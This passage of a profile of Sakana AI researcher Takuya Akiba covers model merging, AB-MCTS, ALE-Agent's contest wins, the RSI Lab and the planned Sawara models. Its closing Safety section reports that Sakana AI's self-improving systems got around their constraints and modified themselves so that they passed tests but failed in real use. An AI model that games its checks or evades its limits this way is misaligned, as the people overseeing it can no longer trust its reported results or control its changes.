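The team also merged Shisa Gamma into the language part of LLaVA, an English model that answers questions about images. On questions about photographs of Japanese subjects, the merged model scored 51.2, compared with 41.1 for LLaVA and 40.5 for Japanese Stable VLM, which Akiba and Makoto Shing had built at Stability AI. According to Sakana AI (2024), when the merged model was asked about a green traffic light, it called the light blue, as Japanese speakers do.

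### Limits of merging, and what followed

A search that tries 1,000 recipes may find one that happens to suit its practice problems. Akiba and his co-authors guarded against this by keeping the 250 test problems out of the search. They also avoided the problem collection's official training set, because the mathematics models had already trained on it. The layer-merging scores still have a small bias, because the team tried every combination of models and reported the best.

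The team answered another objection, that a person still has to choose suitable source models, by adding irrelevant ones, such as Arabic and biomedical models. Accuracy fell from 50.0 to 48.4 with four of them and to 40.8 with eight, so the search can tolerate a few bad choices. But it cannot merge the weights of unrelated models. Layer merging is less restricted in principle, but the scaling factors failed when one source model had been fine-tuned for much longer than the other. Akiba and colleagues also acknowledged that merged models inherit their sources' faults and sometimes give incoherent answers.

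Akiba started the project, wrote its design document and began the weight-merging experiments. Yujin Tang led the work on layers, Shing extended the method to images, Qi Sun helped with the software and testing, and Ha advised. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025. By then, the method was available in mergekit, the standard merging software, and in Optuna's library of search methods.

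The scores date from early 2024, and GPT-4 was far ahead even then. The merging method has stayed relevant longer. CycleQD (2025), which Akiba co-wrote with So Kuroki, Taishi Nakamura and Tang, merges models that specialize in coding, databases and operating systems, and changes which skill it optimizes from one round to the next.

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), which Akiba did not co-author, extended this work by removing the need to divide the weights into fixed groups, such as layers, before merging. Its method cuts two models at a random point and mixes the parts before and after the cut in different proportions. It also limits the total reward available for each test example, so a model gains most by solving examples that few others can, and it pairs models with different strengths. With random changes added, the method evolved a small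 network from scratch to read handwritten digits.

Evolution may not be the most efficient way to find a merging recipe. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next trial. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), it gives competitive merges with far fewer tests when only the mixing proportions need to be set. Akiba's best weight merge was roughly this kind of problem, with six numbers to set. Automating the search probably mattered more there than using an evolutionary algorithm.

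### AB-MCTS: a new answer or a better one

Akiba's next search project left the models unchanged and used more computation on each problem, an approach called inference-time scaling. A language model can give many different answers to the same question, so one method is to ask repeatedly and keep the best. This never improves an answer that is nearly right. Another method is to show the model its answer with feedback, such as the tests a program failed, and ask for a revision, though repeated revision can waste effort if the first answer was bad.

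*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS). The answers form a tree, with each revision branching off the answer it revises. At each step, the program chooses whether to request a new answer or a revision of an existing one.

One version makes this decision with two probability curves, one for the scores of new answers and one for the scores of revisions. Two numbers define each curve, and both start at 0.5. A score of *r*, between 0 and 1, adds *r* to the first number and 1 − *r* to the second. If three new answers have scored 0.8, 0 and 0.2, their curve has the numbers 1.5 and 2.5 and an average of 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. If two revisions have scored 0.8 and 0.9, their curve has the numbers 2.2 and 0.8 and an average of about 0.73.

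The program draws a random score from each curve and takes the option with the higher score. Here it usually continues with an existing answer but sometimes generates a new one, which reduces the risk that it stops trying new answers too early. If it continues, it chooses an existing answer by another random draw, then uses the same method to choose between revising that answer and moving on to one of its existing revisions.

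The team tested the method on competitive programming problems. The search used the results of public tests, but a program counted as correct only if it also passed hidden ones. With 128 calls to GPT-4o or 512 to DeepSeek-V3 per problem, every version of AB-MCTS solved more problems than either repeated asking or an ordinary tree search with a fixed number of branches. With DeepSeek-V3 the advantage appeared only after about 64 calls, so the method is of little use when few calls are allowed. One version beat repeated asking on all three Kaggle tasks tested, and another did slightly worse than repeated asking on one of them.

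AB-MCTS also needs a reliable way to score answers during the search, such as the tests that come with programs, and many other tasks have nothing comparable. Sakana AI (2025) later reported that models from several companies, working together under AB-MCTS, outperformed any one of the models alone.

Kou Misaki wrote the software and designed the algorithm with Akiba, who started and coordinated the project. Yuichi Inoue led the experiments and is first author of the version that appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

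### ALE-Bench and ALE-Agent

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) brought Akiba back to programming contests. The test uses 40 past problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest. In a heuristic contest, nobody knows an efficient way to find the best possible answer, so entrants compete to find the best one they can. In one problem, they choose any 50 of 1,000 food orders and plan a short route that collects each meal before delivering it. Akiba's co-authors included Naohiro Takahashi and Yoichi Iwata, two old teammates from Unagi who now worked at AtCoder. Iwata had also co-written the Ant Book.

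AtCoder converts an entrant's rank in each contest into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500. Humans averaged 1,260 on these problems. Among language models that had to produce a program without revising it, OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 1,044. The smaller o4-mini reached 1,520 when it had four hours to revise its programs.

That average would put o4-mini in the top 22 per cent of human contestants, but AtCoder's official rating formula put it in the top 12 per cent. The formula rewards very good results without penalising bad ones, which suits people who may skip contests but overrates an AI system with uneven results. The paper therefore recommended the average.

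ALE-Agent is the company's own system for these contests. In its original form, it worked as follows:

1. A language model reads the problem and writes several programs.
2. The agent runs each program on 50 test cases, checking first how many it handles correctly and then how well it scores.
3. It takes the most promising program and requests 30 revisions in parallel. For each one, the model plans an improvement, makes three attempts at it, and keeps the best.
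4. It adds the revisions to the collection and repeats the process, without returning to a program it has already expanded.

The instructions also include expert advice on methods such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and accepts some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck. The team measured the effect of each part on ten problems, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

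| Version | Average performance | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 1,167 | $8 |
| With expert advice and repeated attempts | 1,264 | $11 |
| With 30 parallel revisions as well | 1,879 | $100 |

Most of the gain came with the wide search, at nine times the cost. The full agent wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, far more than a person could. It did much better on short contests of around four hours (2,285) than on those lasting one or two weeks (1,474), where people have time to develop more sophisticated ideas.

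Kohki Horie designed and wrote ALE-Agent, and Yuki Imajuku built the benchmark and led the experiments. Akiba started and managed the project and helped design the benchmark.

### From 21st place to first

In May 2025 ALE-Agent competed live in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 047 and finished 21st among about 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. On 14 December it won contest 058, ahead of 804 people. Sakana AI said this was the first known case of an AI agent winning a major optimisation contest in real time.

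In contest 058, entrants had to plan production over 500 steps, with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. The organisers expected them to choose an overall plan first and then refine its details by simulated annealing. ALE-Agent could also rebuild large parts of its plan during refinement, which helped it escape poor plans. It gave value to machines that were not yet running, a trick its developers call "virtual power".

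In four hours the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, at a total cost of about $1,300. By then it also summarised what it had learned from earlier attempts and used those notes to write new programs.

Sakana AI described the result as a novel algorithm, but Iwata pointed out that the human runner-up had also used large changes to escape poor plans. ALE-Agent's advantage seems to have been the variety of ways it could rebuild a plan. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, was stunned by the win, though he thought people were still better at the part that required insight from experiments. The agent's record was uneven, and even after this win its rating would have placed it only 66th among active contestants.

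Other AI systems soon went further. At the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model, which came second, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. In 2026 the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system easily beat all the human finalists, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system also solved all five problems in the division for exact algorithms.

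### ShinkaEvolve and the 2025 ICFP contest

In 2025, Akiba used a colleague's search tool, ShinkaEvolve, in a contest he entered. The tool improves a program by evolution, using language models to make the changes. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) designed it to need fewer attempts than earlier systems. It keeps a collection of programs and usually picks one that scores well and has few descendants. A language model then edits that program, rewrites it or combines it with another. If the result looks nearly identical to an existing program, a second model checks whether it is different enough to be worth running. The tool also learns which language models produce the largest improvements and uses them more often.

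The ICFP contest, which Akiba's team Unagi had won in 2013, allows any tools, including AI. The 2025 task was to map an unknown maze with as few queries as possible. Unagi had decided against general-purpose logic solvers in 2013, but this time built its approach around one. The team translated everything it knew about the maze into a logical formula, and the solver searched for a maze that satisfied it.

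A teammate wrote the first translation, which worked well on small mazes but was too slow on large ones. Akiba (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve in Action*, describes how ShinkaEvolve improved this code over 320 trials, for about $60:

| Maze | Solving time before | Solving time after |
|---|---|---|
| 18 rooms | 2.86 s | 0.44 s |
| 24 rooms | 127 s | 13 s |

The original formula directly specified which door of one room connected to which door of another. ShinkaEvolve's most important change was to add an intermediate step specifying which room each door leads to. If 24 rooms had six doors each, for example, a door could connect to any of 144 doors, but those doors would belong to only 24 rooms. The solver could work out the connections between rooms first and the exact doors later.

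The faster code made 30-room mazes practical, and Unagi won the contest. People had chosen the overall strategy, written the starting code and the testing tools, and devised methods for other parts of the task. They also saw that the idea about doors applied more generally and added it by hand to a solver for different problems. Akiba, writing for the company that makes the tool, credited it with a significant contribution to the score, but nobody measured how the team would have placed without it.

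### Authorship of other Sakana AI research

ML Anthology lists Akiba on eight main-conference papers from 2025 and 2026, including AB-MCTS, ALE-Bench and CycleQD. He is the last author on five of the eight, a position that in computer science often goes to the senior researcher. He is not an author of three well-known Sakana AI projects: ShinkaEvolve; The AI Scientist, which produces research papers automatically; and the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code.

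Shing is the first author of two of the others. TAID is about transferring knowledge from one language model to another, and DiffusionBlocks is about training a network one block at a time. Misaki and Akiba wrote *String Seed of Thought*, about prompting models to give more varied answers. Nakamura and Yoav Gelberg led the remaining two. Nakamura's paper, Drop-Upcycling, is about training models made of many specialised parts, and Gelberg's is about extending the length of text an already trained model can handle.

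## Chief Scientist: building language models and his public views

Akiba mostly worked on systems that used other companies' language models in his first years at Sakana AI, then turned to building language models in 2026. He was still a research scientist in May 2024, but was Chief Scientist by 26 October 2026, when he spoke at the company's symposium in Tokyo (Sakana AI, 2026). The title probably describes a research role more than a place in top management, because Sakana AI's list of leaders includes the three founders, the chief financial officer and a scientific adviser, but not Akiba.

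### The RSI Lab

Akiba leads the language-model team at Sakana AI's Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Lab, which opened in June 2026 with three teams. In RSI, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help with the next round. The second team builds world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment so that a robot can check a plan before acting. The third studies RSI itself.

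When it founded the lab, Sakana AI described four phases:

1. Build "agent-native" models, meant from the start for using tools and carrying out long tasks instead of for chat.
2. Use them to run The AI Scientist.
3. Have AI agents write and test the code of the models they run on.
4. Spread the technology to countries and institutions that lack huge computing clusters.

Akiba's team is responsible for the language models in the first phase.

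The company says it wants the self-improvement system that needs the fewest attempts rather than the one that uses the most computing power. One of its examples, ALE-Agent, is weak. The company says the agent won its contest by learning from its failures, "not by burning more inference", but in the same announcement it credits the agent with "massive inference-time scaling". ShinkaEvolve, which solved some optimisation problems in 150 attempts, is a better example.

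### Namazu: adapting other people's models

Sakana Namazu, released in 2026, is based on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Akiba's team post-trains them, changing their skills and behaviour after the first and largest stage of training. He said the team had reduced geopolitical bias, improved the model's understanding of Japanese culture, and taught it to communicate in ways that feel more natural to Japanese users. Faisal (2026) reports in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* that the original models came from Meta and DeepSeek.

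A smaller version followed on 25 November. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. This time the company also continued the pre-training, as Akiba had done with Mistral's model at Stability AI, before post-training. Japan's GENIAC programme, which supports domestic work on generative AI, helped fund the research.

Averaged over 25 tests, Namazu Small scored higher than both NVIDIA's finished version of Nano and an NVIDIA model about four times its size. The average probably overstates its general ability, because many of the tests measure skills that Sakana AI had trained for, such as searching the web and answering questions about long documents. It improved much less on questions that it had to answer from memory. This is roughly as expected, since models learn most of what they know in pre-training, and NVIDIA had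 done most of that.

### Sawara: starting from scratch

At the symposium, Akiba announced a series of language models, provisionally named Sakana Sawara, that the company will pre-train itself. Because Sawara won't derive from any other model, the team can choose all of its training data and methods. It will be agent-native, by which Akiba means designed for coding, long tasks and reasoning with tools.

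He said Sawara will be the basis of both Sakana AI's products and its RSI research. The research is the stronger reason to start from scratch. Researchers can't use a downloaded model to study how a change in early training affects the finished model, because someone else has already chosen how to do that training.

Akiba said pre-training of Sawara Small would begin in December 2026 and that, if all went well, the company would release the weights in spring 2027. A larger model would follow. He said he could share little else because Sawara was still in development.

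David Ha, the chief executive, said the larger version of Sawara would come later in 2027 and the smaller one was for customers to run on their own computers, according to 凤凰网's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026). Faisal reports that Ha wants Sawara to serve Japan's factories, government offices and defence agencies. AI agents will help plan the pre-training experiments, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (2026). On 2 December, Sakana AI was still calling Sawara an upcoming model.

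### Why build models now?

Akiba had little to report about Sawara, so he spent much of his talk on strategy. He began by distinguishing the agent layer from the model layer. Work at the agent layer involves finding good ways to use existing strong models, as in ALE-Agent and AB-MCTS. He had enjoyed this work and it had gone well, but he thought the model layer had recently become attractive again.

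One reason was that open models had come close to the best closed ones and were good enough for real work. Another was cost, since data, training recipes and software had become easier to get. But Akiba put more weight on specialisation. A company can now train a model by reinforcement learning on its own tools and tasks. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Akiba said these specialised models sometimes outperform general ones.

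These are good reasons to build Namazu but weaker ones to build Sawara, because a company can specialise an open model without paying to pre-train a new one, and it gains less by starting again as open models improve. Falling costs make Sawara affordable, but the case for building it therefore rests mostly on control and on what the RSI researchers can do with it.

### "A research competition"

Akiba thought that building language models is more of a research competition than outsiders might think. He agreed that developers compete to use more and more GPUs, but said many people wrongly imagine that most of the computing power goes into the final training run, which produces the released model. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final runs accounted for only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development. A large share of the rest went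 into trial and error.

He summed this up as a product:

progress = compute × research efficiency

Compute determines how many experiments a team can run, and research efficiency is how much it learns from each. Akiba thought people underestimated efficiency. Over ten years he had seen huge differences between researchers, some of whom were very good at designing experiments that yield as much information as possible.

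To illustrate such a difference, suppose a team has to choose between two mixes of training data, A and B, and wants the one that gives lower error.

| Size of test model | Error with mix A | Error with mix B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| 1 billion parameters | 3.00 | 3.05 |

A team that ran only the first test would choose B. The second test suggests that A improves faster with size and would probably do better in a much larger model. Training the full-sized model twice would be more reliable but enormously expensive. According to a Sakana AI job advertisement, Akiba's team similarly uses small experiments to estimate how results will change with scale, and how uncertain those estimates are, before it applies a method to the large model.

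Optuna is an example of greater efficiency from Akiba's own career, since stopping poor trials early lets a team learn more from the same computing time. But anyone can use Optuna for free, and an advance in efficiency puts a team ahead only until its competitors have it too.

Akiba said that a team's efficiency today comes from combining "talent density", a high concentration of very able people, with large-scale use of AI. He cares more about talent density than headcount and called his group "the most talent-dense team I have ever seen." He offered no measure of this, and he was recruiting at the time.

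### Partial RSI

Akiba thinks using AI for research leads naturally to RSI. His team already relies on AI, though probably not on Sakana AI's own models. Sawara might take over some of that work and so help develop the next Sawara. Akiba called this "fractional RSI", or partial RSI in the Japanese version of the talk, and hoped Sawara would gradually do more of the work.

Akiba's version of RSI is modest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the company's scientific adviser, told the same audience that RSI means a system that learns to improve how it learns, then how it makes those improvements, and so on. In Akiba's version, people can still choose the goals, plan most of the experiments and decide what to keep. Sawara writing the code that filters its successor's training data would presumably count as RSI in this sense.

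As a small model from a first attempt, Sawara will probably be worse at research than the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which the team can pay to use. To be of much help, it would have to be cheaper, or better at some narrow job after training on the team's own tools. The specialisation Akiba described makes the second possible, but he presented no results.

### Can a smaller lab keep up?

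Akiba's formula is encouraging for a small lab because efficiency counts as much as compute. But a lab with a twentieth of a competitor's compute needs twenty times the efficiency to progress as fast. With five times the efficiency, it would progress a quarter as fast.

Suppose partial RSI meant that each version of Sawara made the team 10 per cent more efficient. The gains would compound, but the team would need 32 versions to become twenty times as efficient, even if the larger lab didn't improve. With gains of 50 per cent, it would need eight.

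The Epoch AI estimate helps the smaller lab less than it may seem to. If most compute goes into experiments, a lab with twenty times the compute can run twenty times as many, which gives it an advantage in research as well as in the size of its final model.

Small labs may be at less of a disadvantage than simply multiplying compute by efficiency suggests. Large labs probably repeat themselves and try their best ideas first, so twenty times the experiments may give much less than twenty times the progress. If progress grew with the square root of compute, the smaller lab would need only about 4.5 times the efficiency to keep up. It can also copy what others publish and avoid repeating their failures. But copying is more useful for following the leaders than for passing them, and some effects appear only in models too large for a small lab to train.

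A harder problem is that the two factors aren't independent. Using AI on a large scale takes money and compute, so a lab with more compute can also make its research more efficient.

Talented people are harder to hire in large numbers, and Akiba's colleague Robert Lange gave a reason to think they still matter. Lange, who spoke after Akiba for the RSI team, compared many automated research systems to "hyperparameter tuning on steroids", according to Sakana AI. They can rewrite code, but they explore a narrower range of ideas than people do. Lange added that 80 per cent of his own work as a scientist is trial and error that never reaches the final paper, so language models are trained on very little of this kind of work.

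AI already does some of the work, though. Ha told the symposium that three years earlier the company had looked for interns who could come up with ideas, run experiments and collect the results. An AI agent can now do this, so the company expects its interns to think like professors. If agents keep improving, a small lab that relies on talented people may lose some of its advantage.

Akiba's argument is much more convincing as a plan for building useful, specialised models at reasonable cost than as a plan for matching the largest labs, which he did not promise in the talk.

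### What changed after 2024

In 2024 Akiba told the University of Tokyo that making models ever larger took no special creativity, and he praised Sakana AI for taking a different approach. Two years later he said it was "100% true" that developers were competing to use more GPUs, and he was preparing to pre-train a model himself.

His opinion of what makes good research has changed less. He still values ideas over size, and he spent much of the 2026 talk trying to show that the GPU race rewards ideas too. But he seems to have stopped assuming that a company interested in ideas should leave pre-training to others. He already had some experience with pre-training, having helped train a Japanese model from scratch at Stability AI in 2023.

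Sakana AI changed course at the same time. Ha said that avoiding the cost of training large models had been farsighted when the company began, but that training from scratch had now become practical, 凤凰网 reports. Akiba's public position matched company strategy in both years. He may well have helped shape that strategy, but neither the interview nor the talk shows how far he would disagree with it.

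### Safety

Akiba did not discuss AI safety, misuse or regulation in the 2024 interview or in the published version of the 2026 talk, though that version is an edited excerpt and he may have said more in the talk itself. He said every step of Sawara's development would be transparent to the company, but he valued this because it would widen the scope of RSI research.

Others at Sakana AI have been more explicit. In the symposium talk, Lange called safety "really important", argued for using AI to develop AI safely instead of stopping progress, and suggested that AI scientists could study the inner workings of models and monitor their written reasoning. When Sakana AI founded the lab, it acknowledged that its systems had found ways around their constraints and changed themselves in ways that passed tests but failed in real use. It called such failures the central engineering problem of RSI.

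Akiba's team will face a version of this problem with Sawara Small. Once the company releases the weights, anyone can modify the model, and the company cannot take back the copies. In the published talk, Akiba did not say what safety tests the team would run before the release.
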